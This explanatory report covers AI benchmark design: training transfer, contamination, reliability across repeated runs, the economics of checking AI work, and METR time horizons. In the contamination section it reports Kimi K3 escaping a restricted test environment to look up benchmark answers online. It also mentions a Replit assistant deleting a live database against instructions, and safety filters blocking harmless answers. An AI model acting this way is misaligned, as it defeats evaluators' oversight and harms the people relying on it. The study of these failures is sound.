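Mehta, Ritchie and Chen, who work at the data company Surge AI, tested this in October 2026. They used reinforcement learning to train Kimi K2.7 Code, an open model, on 1,700 programming tasks written by experts, then evaluated it on six outside benchmarks.

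| Benchmark | Type of work | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | Fixing problems in existing software | 60.1% | 64.8% |
| DeepSWE | Adding features to existing software | 31.0% | 43.4% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Command-line tasks | 67.4% | 82.0% |
| Terminal-Bench 3 | Longer, harder command-line tasks | 1.4% | 12.1% |
| Terminal-Bench 4 | A revision of Terminal-Bench 3 | 0.0% | 7.6% |
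| SWE-Marathon | Building complete systems over several hours | 5.0% | 25.0% |

The model seems to have learned better working habits more than new facts. Before training, its typical failed attempt on DeepSWE still passed 86% of the tests for the new feature. It would miss one requirement, or test only the cases its code already handled. On tasks it newly solved, the trained model worked through the whole specification and kept track of what its changes might break. The scoring had encouraged this by giving partial credit for each requirement met, but no credit if the model broke an existing feature.

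The SWE-Marathon result is striking because nothing in the training lasted nearly as long, but the gain was only from one task to five out of 20. All six benchmarks involve software, so the experiment shows transfer to longer and harder programming but doesn't test transfer to other professions.

*EnterpriseBench CORECRAFT* is closer to office work. It simulates the customer support department of an online shop for computer parts, with over 2,500 records and 23 tools. GLM 4.6, an open model, trained on 1,000 tasks there, such as deciding whether a customer qualifies for a refund. Its pass rate on 150 unseen tasks from the same shop then rose 11.4 points, from 25.4% to 36.8%. On three outside tests of customer service and tool use, it gained between 4.5 and 7.4 points. The smaller gains outside the shop suggest that some of what the model learned was specific to the shop, although the tests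 may also differ in how much room they leave for improvement.

There is some evidence that training in one field can improve a model's performance in quite different ones. Mehta, Ritchie and Chen cite earlier work by their group in which training on office tasks that included no programming raised a model's score on SWE-Bench Pro from 20.5% to 26.3%. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026), a study of small models, found that reinforcement learning on ordinary chat requests improved maths and coding almost as much as training on maths did. A second model scored the chat answers, so even training without exact checks seems to help with tasks whose answers can be checked exactly. The study did not cover long tasks that agents carry out with tools.

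Others doubt that reinforcement learning adds much new ability. Yue and colleagues argued in 2025 that much of the gain on reasoning tasks comes from making a model more likely to give answers it could already produce occasionally. This fits the near-misses on DeepSWE. Even so, the gain matters, because an employer would much rather have an assistant that gets the accounts right nine times in ten than one that could do so but usually doesn't.

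Surge AI sells training tasks and benefits if buyers believe that a small set improves a model broadly. Its two experiments are still good evidence that habits such as checking every requirement carry over to similar work. But they give no reason to expect such training to teach a model a warehouse's unwritten stock-taking procedure, which it has to learn from the people who work there.

### Practice and contamination

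A high benchmark score may come from practice on similar tasks or from contamination, which means that the test items leaked into the training data. Training on a thousand invented month-end closes teaches a model something useful to an accountant. A model that memorised the answers to a benchmark's 100 tasks may score just as well but fail on the next company's books.

Researchers can take precautions against contamination, in which benchmark tasks leak into the training data. Mehta, Ritchie and Chen compared every training task with the six benchmarks and found no overlap. They also collected their training data before four of the benchmarks came out, so those tasks could not have leaked into it. The gains on those four benchmarks were statistically significant, so contamination is unlikely to explain them.

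Huxiu's *大模型数据的隐秘江湖* (2026), an account of the Chinese data industry, describes firms that help developers raise their scores by selling them reworded test questions, which a simple search for copied text would miss. It also describes firms that build a benchmark and then sell practice material from the same source.

Even when nobody cheats, it can be hard to tell how much of a benchmark score reflects general skill and how much reflects familiarity with the test's conventions. Mercor both publishes benchmarks and sells training data, and Foody says the company's work for AI developers and for other businesses relies on the same experts and evaluation methods. A developer who buys from such a company may get entirely new tasks that follow the same conventions as the public test. A model trained on them would have real skill, but its score might overstate how well it does on tasks written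 by someone else.

Models can also inflate their scores by finding answers during a test, even when none leaked into their training data. Constantin recounts that in August 2026, Kimi K3 escaped from a restricted test environment and looked for a benchmark's answers online. When Moonshot compared K3.1 Pro with its competitors on a financial analysis test, it gave zero to competitors' runs in which the model had looked up the reference answers.

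Contamination could also affect GDPval. Its public tasks have been available since 2025, so later models may have trained on them or on close copies, though the public set leaves out the professionals' finished work, which gives models less to memorise. OpenAI could check by having experts judge the same model on the public tasks and the unreleased ones. If the model did much better on the public tasks, and older models did not, the likely reason would be contamination or practice on very similar tasks.

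## Can an average score show that a model is dependable?

An average score shows how often a model succeeds, but not whether it will succeed again on the same task. Reliability covers how consistent, robust and predictable a system is, and how much harm its failures do. Two models with the same average score can differ so much in reliability that an employer would need to supervise them quite differently.

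### Two ways to score 90%

Suppose two models each process 90% of a company's invoices correctly. The steady model always fails on invoices in foreign currencies, which make up a tenth of the total, and never fails on the rest. The erratic model has a 10% chance of failing each time it processes an invoice. If the company runs every invoice through both models five times, the steady model gets 90% of them right all five times, while the erratic model gets only about 59% (0.9⁵) right all five times.

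The steady model is easier to supervise. Once the company notices the pattern, it can give foreign-currency invoices to a person and leave the others to the model. No such rule works for the erratic model, so the company has to have a person check every invoice or accept that one in ten will be wrong.

The erratic model's one advantage is that repetition exposes its mistakes. If the company runs each invoice three times and takes the majority answer, the erratic model's accuracy rises to about 97%, while the steady model repeats its mistakes. But repetition doesn't help once a model has acted, for example by sending a payment.

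### Repeated runs of real tasks

Real models fall between these extremes. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) gave agents 507 business tasks, such as refunding part of an order or giving an employee access to an application. They ran each task 20 times and used a program to check the company's records afterwards. Claude Opus 5 had the highest average score, 66.5%, and completed 47.5% of the tasks on all 20 runs. A purely erratic model with the same average would have completed only 0.03% of the tasks on all 20 runs, so Opus 5 was much closer to the steady type. Kimi K3 was less steady. Its average was only nine points lower, at 57.4%, but it completed just 17.6% of the tasks on all 20 runs.

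Many of the failures were hard to spot because the agent made valid changes to the records and finished normally. Its closing message was therefore a poor guide to whether it had done the job.

The model with the best average is not always the most consistent. In *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), a benchmark of programming tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 earned full credit on 26.6% of its runs and GPT-6 Astra on 23.4%. But GPT-6 Astra earned full credit on all five runs for 15 tasks, compared with nine for Opus 5.5. Opus 5.5 succeeded at least once on 47 tasks, compared with 36 for GPT-6 Astra. A programmer who can test several attempts and keep the best would do better with Opus 5.5. GPT-6 Astra would suit someone who wants to find out which tasks a model can handle and then stop checking its work on them.

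Average scores are still a reasonable guide to which models are more consistent. *OpenGameEval* (2026), a test of agents in a game engine, reports a correlation of 0.90 between models' rankings on a single try and their rankings when all five tries had to succeed. But the success rate was about 31 points lower when all five tries had to succeed than when one was enough, so the average was a poor guide to how dependable the models were.

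### Four dimensions of reliability

Consistency is only one part of reliability. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) uses 12 metrics in four dimensions. Its broader definition of reliability comes from aviation, nuclear power and car manufacturing, where engineers measure how systems fail as well as how often.

| Dimension | Question | What the metrics cover |
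|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Does the agent behave the same way each time? | Outcomes, types of action, order of actions, resources used |
| Robustness | Does it still work when conditions change? | Faulty tools, changed data formats, reworded instructions |
| Predictability | Does its stated confidence show when it is likely to fail? | Calibration, discrimination, and a score that combines them |
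| Safety | How much harm do its failures do? | How often it breaks rules, how serious the violations are |

The preprint covered 14 models released over 18 months, and the conference version covers 15 released over 24 months. The researchers tested the agents on two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. They used 165 GAIA questions, which require web browsing, reading files and multi-step reasoning. τ-bench simulates customer service, and they left out 24 of its 50 airline tasks because earlier work had found errors in them.

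Each agent attempted every task five times under identical conditions, and also attempted five paraphrased versions of it. The researchers then repeated the tasks with deliberate tool faults at a rate of 20%, and with changed data formats. After each task, they asked the agent how confident it was. They also used a model to search the records for broken rules, such as changing a booking without permission.

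To measure the consistency of outcomes, they calculated the following for each task, where p is the share of runs that succeeded, and averaged the results:

(2p − 1)²

A task scores 1 for consistency if the model succeeds on all five runs or fails on all five. Four successes out of five score 0.36, and an even split would score 0. A model that always fails therefore gets a perfect score, so the metric is only useful alongside accuracy.

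*New Paper*, a blog post about the preprint by Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan, gave a range of 30% to 75% for this metric. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the project's results page, later explained that the original formula was wrong because it gave a score of zero to any task with mixed results. The corrected scores run from 0.55 to 0.87. The old range is still informative because it is in effect the share of tasks on which all five runs had the same outcome. Even the most consistent model in the preprint had mixed results on about a quarter of the tasks.

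### Modest gains in reliability

Both versions of the study conclude that reliability improved only modestly while accuracy rose substantially. Reliability rose moderately on τ-bench and barely at all on GAIA, perhaps because τ-bench's customer service tasks follow a more regular structure than GAIA's open-ended research tasks.

The dimensions improved unevenly. Agents tended to choose similar actions on each run but in a different order, and larger models were often less consistent than smaller ones. Most agents handled faulty tools well, but many did worse when a request was reworded, for instance from "cancel my subscription" to "end my plan". Newer models broke fewer rules in the customer service tasks, though charging or refunding the wrong amount remained the most common violation.

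Predictability has two parts, calibration and discrimination. A model is well calibrated if it succeeds about 80% of the time when it reports 80% confidence. It has good discrimination if it reports more confidence when it is right than when it is wrong. The erratic invoice model could report 90% confidence on every invoice and be perfectly calibrated, but its confidence wouldn't help anyone decide which invoices to check. Calibration has improved noticeably in recent models. Discrimination has generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models do worse than older ones.

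Whether "modest" is the right word depends partly on the scale. The models' accuracy on the tracker ranges from 16.7% to 80.0%, while their overall reliability ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87. But even the least accurate model scores at least 0.94 for coping with faulty tools and changed formats, which leaves little room for improvement on those metrics. The most reliable model falls 0.13 short of a perfect score, less than half the least reliable model's shortfall of 0.31.

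### Evidence from later models

The tracker now includes GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7, all released after the models in the preprint. Their accuracy rose noticeably, but their reliability rose much less. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. By late 2026, none of the four was still among the strongest models.

*Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) examines agents whose accuracy is already high. The agents had to reproduce the results of scientific papers from the original code and data. In repeated runs with a small sample of five OpenAI models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, the more accurate agents were also more consistent. But although 93% of the runs succeeded, the agents' average stated confidence was only 32%, and no agent's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better than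 guessing, so a user could not rely on it to decide which results to check.

Agents may also be less robust than the Princeton scores indicate. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) compares agents' performance on ordinary tasks and on versions with added hazards. The five models that did best on the ordinary tasks solved 92.9% of them, but only 46.3% of the hazardous versions. GPT-6 Astra rose from fifth place on the ordinary tasks to first on the hazardous versions. More of the loss came from tasks that a model now failed on all four attempts than from tasks it solved only sometimes, so running the agent again would often not have helped. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that their tests included only some of the changes that agents meet in practice.

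### How the conclusion could be wrong

Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan list three ways they might be wrong about reliability, one of which is that their choice of dimensions and metrics is partly subjective. They reply that they drew both from established engineering fields and settled on them before running any experiments, so they could not have picked metrics because they showed slow progress. This is a good safeguard against bias, but other reasonable metrics might still give a different result.

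Reliability might also stop mattering once accuracy is high enough. If a model fails on only 1% of tasks, an employer might not care that the failures are unpredictable. Rabanser and colleagues think that agents working alone in high-stakes settings would need 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy for this to hold, and doubt that language models are on track to reach it. A company that processes 10,000 invoices a month would have 100 errors a month at 99% accuracy, ten a month at 99.9%, and about one a year at 99.999%.

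The objection is partly right. Very high accuracy makes outcomes consistent, because a model that succeeds 99% of the time on average cannot score below about 0.96 on the consistency formula over many runs. At 90% accuracy, the score can be as low as 0.64. But the remaining failures may be impossible to predict, and some may be very harmful. How much that matters depends on the work, and people do plenty of office work acceptably with error rates well above one in a thousand.

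Reliability could be improving quickly even if accuracy is improving faster. Extending the study's linear trend would give perfect reliability in about three years. The researchers reject that forecast because they expect each tenfold reduction in unreliability to be as hard as the one before, so going from 99% to 99.9% would take about as much effort as going from 90% to 99%. This is plausible, but two years of results on two benchmarks are not enough to test it.

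### Easy questions, asked 16 times

The most recent evidence on consistency comes from *Humanity's First Exam*, published by Kelly and colleagues in November 2026. It has 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 groups of four, and each group tests the same skill with different details. The researchers ran 18 models six times on each question and used the results to estimate how often a model would answer all four questions in a group correctly four times each, or 16 correct answers in a row.

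The top five models gave the right answer on 96% to 98% of single tries, but on average they passed the 16-answer test for only 86% of the groups. Small differences on single tries became large ones:

| Model | Correct on a single try | Groups passed with 16 correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |

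Safety filters account for 4.4 points of Opus 5.5's shortfall, because they blocked its answers to some harmless questions.

A model that was right 97% of the time and made its mistakes at random would pass only about 61% of the groups (0.97¹⁶). The top models did much better because their mistakes were concentrated in particular questions. Across all 18 models, roughly half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong on all six tries, and half from questions that it got right only sometimes. Failing one question only weakly predicted failing the others in its group. In one group about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version, while nearly all answers to the other three versions were correct.

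Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, mostly misjudged positions or directions and miscounted objects. An AI judge sorted the errors, and a second judge from another company gave almost the same share. Extra reasoning did little to fix the perception errors. When the researchers raised Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from low to high, its pass rate rose from 55.1% to 97.5% on maths and symbol manipulation, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on vision. An employer can therefore expect more consistent results from text-only work than from work with photographs or diagrams.

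The 86% figure probably understates how consistent the top models are on everyday questions, because the researchers kept only questions that some model had already answered incorrectly. It also does not show that models are less consistent than people. Individual people working without tools answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly, even after the researchers had removed the questions people found hardest. The top models scored higher than that on a single try. Nobody took the 16-answer test, but a person who made mistakes at random on 9.2% of questions would pass it only about a fifth of the time.

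### When to check the work

Whether an employer can tolerate an unreliable model depends on how long the task takes by hand, how long the model's work takes to check, and how much damage a missed error does. Suppose a task takes a person 60 minutes, and a model does it almost for free but gets it wrong 10% of the time. Checking takes 10 minutes and catches every error, and the person then redoes any task the model got wrong. An uncaught error takes c minutes to fix later.

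| Approach | Expected minutes per task | If c = 30 | If c = 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person does the task | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Model does it, person checks | 10 + 0.1 × 60 | 16 | 16 |
| Model does it, nobody checks | 0.1 × c | 3 | 60 |

Checking is worthwhile if a missed error would waste more than 160 minutes. A 10% error rate is therefore tolerable without checking for, say, notes of an internal meeting, and with checking for a customer's refund. The calculation assumes for simplicity that the person never makes mistakes. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) uses a similar formula, but lets the worker choose how thoroughly to check.

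If checking took 55 minutes instead of 10, using the model would take 61 minutes per task, slightly longer than working by hand. *The Checking Problem* (2026), a paper about regulated firms, argues that the work of checking limits the use of AI more than the frequency of errors does. Reviewing everything is worthwhile when a model extracts data from documents, because a person can check a figure much faster than they can find it, but not when the work depends on judgment and checking takes nearly as long as deciding.

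The same arithmetic applies to the two invoice models, which both score 90%. If a person needed 60 minutes to process an invoice, handling the foreign-currency tenth by hand and leaving the rest to the steady model would take an average of 6 minutes of staff time per invoice. The erratic model would require 16 minutes because someone would have to check every invoice.

Real checks also miss errors. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, models a reviewer who is more likely to find an error the longer they look. If an error takes k minutes to find on average, r minutes to fix once found and c minutes to deal with if missed, checking pays only when the model's error rate is above:

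k / (c − r)

With k = 5, r = 10 and c = 600, that threshold is about 0.85%. At error rates above that, a sensible reviewer spends less time checking as the model improves, so better models save time but the share of work sent out with errors stays the same. Quality improves only once the model is good enough that its work doesn't need checking. To be 95% confident that a model has reached that point, an employer would have to check 352 pieces of its work and find no errors.

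Trusting a model too much can lose more time than it saves. In Lijo's example, a reviewer who thinks the model makes a tenth as many errors as it does saves about 12 minutes per task, but loses about 33 minutes overall once the missed errors are counted. Lijo tested this prediction with an AI reviewer checking short briefs based on company filings. When told that errors were ten times rarer than they were, the reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief than when it knew the true rate, and it let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs rather than none. The experiment did not involve human reviewers, who may behave differently.

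Rare disasters can change the decision. Suppose 99% of a model's errors lose 20 minutes each, but the other 1% delete customer records and lose 50,000 minutes each. The average loss per error is then about 520 minutes, well above the 160-minute threshold in the first example. Rabanser and colleagues mention a real case in which an AI assistant from the software company Replit deleted a live database despite instructions not to. They leave safety out of their overall reliability score because averaging it with the other dimensions could hide a small risk of severe harm. An agent that can delete records needs a check before it acts, because a review afterwards would come too late.

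## Is progress gradual or abrupt?

Employers who have worked out how much checking a model's work needs will have to revise that estimate as models improve. Gradual improvement gives them time to adjust, but a sudden jump could make last year's checking rules useless. Two research groups have studied which kind of progress is happening by comparing how often models complete a task with how long it takes a person. METR finds that success drops steeply as software tasks get longer, and that the length of task a model can handle keeps doubling. MIT FutureTech finds that success on ordinary text-based work depends only weakly on length, and that models are improving at short and long tasks alike.

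### METR's time horizon

A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which its estimated success rate falls to a given level, usually 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how the researchers estimate it:

1. Skilled professionals attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity while METR times them. The human time for a task is the geometric mean of the successful attempts, so attempts of one hour and four hours would give two hours.
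2. An agent attempts each task six times, and a program marks each attempt as a success or a failure.
3. METR fits a logistic curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time.
4. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%, and the 80% horizon is where it crosses 80%.

If p is the chance of success and t is the human time, the curve has this form:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = a − b × log₁₀ t

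The left side is the log-odds of success, which is 0 when p is 50% and about 1.39 when p is 80%. A better model has a higher a. The slope is −b, so each tenfold increase in human time lowers the log-odds by b. The curve crosses 50% where log₁₀ t = a/b, and 80% where log₁₀ t = (a − 1.39)/b. METR uses base-2 logarithms, which rescales b but doesn't change the curve.

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours, though it is often misread as how long the agent works. Agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. An agent's chance of success also varies among two-hour tasks and is not 50% on each one. When METR put GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes, the model always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times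 come from people new to the project, so METR compares a two-hour task to two hours of work by a new hire.

The estimates in this table come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, a revision of the test published in January 2026.

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5 to 1.8 hours |
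| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12.2 hours |

The intervals for GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 overlap so much that it is unclear which model ranks higher, but the rise from minutes to hours is far too large to be due to chance.

### Too few long tasks

To find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, researchers need plenty of tasks that it fails, and METR is running out of them. The January revision enlarged the set from 170 tasks to 228 and more than doubled the number that take a person eight hours or more, but only to 31. People had completed five of those 31 under timed conditions, and METR used estimated times for the rest.

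Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, left little room to measure further progress with existing tasks. According to *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, an essay from March 2026, it solved 14 of 19 software engineering tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time. METR first estimated the model's time horizon at about 14.5 hours, then at about 12 after correcting an error in its analysis. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on what the model could do.

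In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented an updated set with much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra now have a horizon of about a work week, and that most of the human times in the new set are estimates. The horizon is therefore approximate, since an estimate of 40 hours could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

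Errors in the human times affect the horizons much more than the trend. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data with this uncertainty included. Including people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out, raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time never changed by more than 10%, because multiplying every human time by the same number moves the whole trend line up or down without changing its slope. An error that grows with task length could make the doubling time wrong too, for example if METR had given its hardest tasks to its fastest people. ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check this.

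### Sixty thousand ratings of ordinary work

Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, studied a much wider range of work. The MIT FutureTech team started from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of what people do in each occupation. They had GPT-4 pick tasks on which a language model might save at least 10% of the time, and wrote each up as one or two concrete assignments with all the information included. Five models from a pool of 41 then answered each assignment.

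People with experience of the work rated each answer from 1 to 9, according to how a manager would probably see it:

| Rating | Meaning | Share of answers at or above this level |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | Needs redoing, wholly or largely | |
| 4–6 | Useful after editing | |
| 7 | Barely good enough to use without edits | 60% |
| 8 | As good as an average worker's | 49.7% |
| 9 | Better than an average worker's | 27% |

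The July 2026 revision of the paper covers 6,648 tasks and over 60,000 ratings. If a rating of 7 or more counts as success, frontier models' success rate on tasks that take a person about an hour and a half rose from about 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to over 70% in the third quarter of 2025. The data end there, so they include no models from 2026.

Success rates fell only slowly as tasks got longer. For frontier models in early 2024, the researchers estimated a success rate of 67% on tasks of about six minutes and 44% on tasks of about five days. Across all 41 models, a tenfold increase in task length lowered the log-odds of success by 0.27. In the March 2026 version of the paper, the drop was 0.31. In about half of the job families, including legal work and healthcare, the effect was too close to zero for the researchers to be sure that length mattered at all.

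Newer models improved by about the same amount on tasks of every length, whereas larger models beat smaller ones mainly on short tasks. Mertens and colleagues call broad improvement across task lengths a "rising tide". They contrast it with "crashing waves", in which a model goes quickly from nearly always failing at tasks of a certain length to nearly always succeeding, and then does the same with longer tasks. Crashing waves would be likely if any mistake made a long task fail, because small gains in accuracy per step would then compound.

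Mertens and colleagues project that, if the trend continues, models will produce usable answers to most of these tasks 88% to 97% of the time by 2030. They call this a fast scenario because it assumes developers can keep increasing computing power as they have so far.

### How different are the two curves?

The slope of METR's curve can be worked out from any model's 50% and 80% horizons. Claude Opus 4.6's were about 12 hours and 70 minutes, so its log-odds of success fell by 1.39 as tasks became 10.3 times as long:

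−1.386 / log₁₀(720 / 70) ≈ −1.37

Mertens and colleagues calculated a slope of −1.08 from the data in METR's original 2025 paper. Opus 4.6's slope is somewhat steeper than that of the earlier models taken together, but both are at least four times as steep as MIT's.

| | Claude Opus 4.6 | METR's 2025 data | MIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slope per tenfold increase in length | −1.37 | −1.08 | −0.27 |
| Success on a task ten times as long as one the model completes half the time | 20% | 25% | 43% |
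| Gain in success, near 50%, when the horizon doubles | 10 points | 8 points | 2 points |

The last row follows from the shape of the logistic curve. Near 50%, a small change in the log-odds changes the success rate by about a quarter as much. Doubling the horizon changes the log-odds by b × log₁₀ 2, or about 0.3b. For Opus 4.6, the success rate therefore changes by 0.25 × 0.3 × 1.37, or about 10 percentage points.

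A doubling of the horizon therefore represents a gain in log-odds five times as large on the steeper curve as on the flatter one, so doubling times are misleading when the slopes differ. Mertens and colleagues found that the length of task models could complete at a given success rate doubled every 2.7 months, faster than on METR's tasks. Yet success on any given task rose by only 8 to 10 percentage points a year. Their curve is nearly flat, so a small rise in success makes the horizon much longer. If it had been as steep as the curve in METR's 2025 data, the same gain in log-odds would have given a doubling time of about 11 months. Mertens and colleagues sensibly prefer to measure progress by the change in success rates.

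By the same arithmetic, if METR's horizons double every four months and the slope is between −1.08 and −1.37, average success on tasks of a given length would rise from 20% to 80% in two to three years. At the pace and slope in the MIT study, that rise would take nearly eight years. Two years is fast for a profession that has to retrain people, but a company that tested models every few months would have warning of the change.

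But both curves are averages, and success on a single task can rise much faster. GPT-5 always solved some two-hour tasks and never solved others, so a later model might go from never solving one of those tasks to always solving it, while the average rises smoothly. A worker who spends most of the day on that task would see an abrupt change that neither curve shows.

### What could explain the gap?

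Mertens and colleagues tested several explanations for the difference in slope. Tasks that take people only seconds, which models nearly always get right, account for little of the steepness of METR's curve. Removing the shortest tasks changed its slope only from −1.08 to −0.99. Pooling many models does not appear to have flattened the MIT curve, since the curves for individual models were mostly no steeper. Errors in the workers' reported task lengths would flatten it, but to hide a slope of −1.08, the typical error would have to be a factor of 5.5, as if people said "an hour" for jobs that really took 11 minutes or five and a half hours.

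The researchers suspect that the kind of task matters more. In METR's tasks, such as finding a subtle bug or implementing a known algorithm, one wrong step can spoil the result, while a memo with one weak paragraph may still be usable. Subject matter alone does not seem to explain the difference, because MIT's computer and mathematical tasks had a slope of −0.29, almost the same as the overall figure.

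The format of the assignments may be a better explanation. Each one had to be self-contained, and the researchers told the models to answer in no more than 700 words. Suppose an accountant says that a report on overspending takes two days, mostly spent collecting figures from other departments. If the prompt supplies the figures, the model's task is much shorter than the accountant's. The study also left out tasks that require opening and editing files or going back and forth with other people, which are among the things that make long projects difficult for agents.

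The studies also mark work differently. METR's automated tests fail code that is nearly right, whereas a person might accept a document with a small error. But a higher standard did not steepen the MIT curve, which had a slope of only −0.21 when the researchers counted just ratings of 9. Automated tests are also not always stricter than people. In follow-up work, METR found that agents did substantially worse when it judged their work as a whole instead of relying on automated tests.

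Inconsistent ratings probably explain part of the gap. If raters gave the wrong verdict a fraction f of the time, equally often in each direction, the measured slope near 50% would be the true slope multiplied by 1 − 2f. With one verdict in five wrong, a true slope of −1.08 would appear as about −0.65. Flattening it to −0.27 would require 37.5% of verdicts to be wrong, but then a perfect model would score only 62.5%. Frontier models in the study scored over 70%, so random errors of this kind cannot explain the whole gap.

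How the tasks were selected could have affected both curves. The MIT team had GPT-4 choose suitable tasks, which may have excluded work that models do badly. If this removed more of the long tasks than the short ones, length would look unimportant among those that remained. METR chose tasks that a program can mark. Its shortest and longest tasks also come from separate collections, so its slope may partly reflect differences between the collections.

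Scoring the same work both ways would settle some of this. Experienced programmers could rate the agents' attempts at METR's tasks from 1 to 9 without seeing the automated results. If the curve became much flatter, human rating would be a large part of the explanation. If it stayed steep, the tasks themselves would be the more likely cause.

### Linear, exponential or accelerating?

The shape of progress also depends on what the vertical axis measures. Suppose a model's 50% horizon grows tenfold every year and its curve has the slope of −1.08 from METR's 2025 data.

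| Year | 50% horizon | log₁₀ of the horizon in hours | Success on a 10-hour task | Failure on a 10-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 minutes | −1 | 10% | 90% |
| 1 | 1 hour | 0 | 25% | 75% |
| 2 | 10 hours | 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | 100 hours | 2 | 75% | 25% |
| 4 | 1,000 hours | 3 | 90% | 10% |

Progress in the same model can look gradual or abrupt depending on how it is measured. The horizon rises ever more steeply when plotted in hours but forms a straight line on a logarithmic scale. Growth in the success rate speeds up and then slows down, though it would look linear to anyone who saw only the middle years. The failure rate falls by about a sixth in the first year and by 60% in the last, which looks like acceleration to an employer who cares about the number of mistakes.

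Most benchmark scores have no natural unit, so going from 40% to 50% on a test may take more or less progress than going from 80% to 90%, depending on which questions the builders included. GDPval's win rate has risen in a roughly straight line, but it has to level off as it approaches 100%. An index that combines many benchmarks avoids that ceiling, but its points don't correspond to anything outside the tests. If such an index rises steadily, squaring it makes the same progress appear to accelerate, and the test results can't show which scale is the true one.

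An advantage of METR's time horizons is that everyone understands an hour of human work. But in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed the results of 26 models on METR's 228 tasks and found that hours are not an even scale of difficulty for models. METR's method assumes that each doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian instead estimated the relationship from the data, and their version predicted results on held-out tasks better. Difficulty hardly increased between two and 30 minutes, but rose fairly steadily outside that range. A model therefore needs to improve much less to go from a three-minute horizon to 30 minutes than from 30 minutes to five hours, although each is a tenfold increase.

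Pass marks can create apparent jumps too. METR's November update included a task in which models design new AI evaluations for its staff. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the staff judged none of the designs useful. A chart of useful designs would therefore show no progress. But METR also rated the designs against a quality bar, and in a year the best models moved from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar". If a slightly better model starts producing designs that METR can use, the chart of useful designs will show a sudden breakthrough, even though the ratings will have risen by only another small step.

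### Did time horizons speed up after 2024?

The doubling time gets shorter as the starting date gets later, on both versions of METR's test.

| Models included | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, January 2026 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

A time horizon that doubles every 196 days grows about 3.6-fold a year, compared with about 10-fold if it doubles every 109 days and 17-fold if it doubles every 89 days. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that growth rose from about threefold a year before 2024 to about tenfold. In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt) had described a smaller change, with doubling times of around 210 days historically, 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025.

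Some of the apparent acceleration comes from the choice of tasks. When METR revised its task set, its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, which made the trend steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, so the old and new sets measure slightly different things. The trend since 2024 is also based on fewer models and depends heavily on long tasks that few people have done.

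Nguyen and Fithian found a range of task lengths in which extra minutes add little difficulty, and this accounts for a bit more of the apparent abruptness. GPT-4o, from May 2024, had a time horizon of about six minutes, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached an hour nine months later. Much of that tenfold rise fell within this range, so it probably overstates how much the models improved.

It cannot explain the rise between Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 and Claude Opus 4.5 in November, when the horizon went from one hour to 5.3 hours, or about 2.4 doublings in nine months. That is a doubling about every 3.7 months, much faster than the flat stretch or the long-run average of six and a half months. Two models with wide confidence intervals are weak evidence on their own, but they fit the trend since 2024, and ErnestScribbler found that errors in the human times barely affect doubling times.

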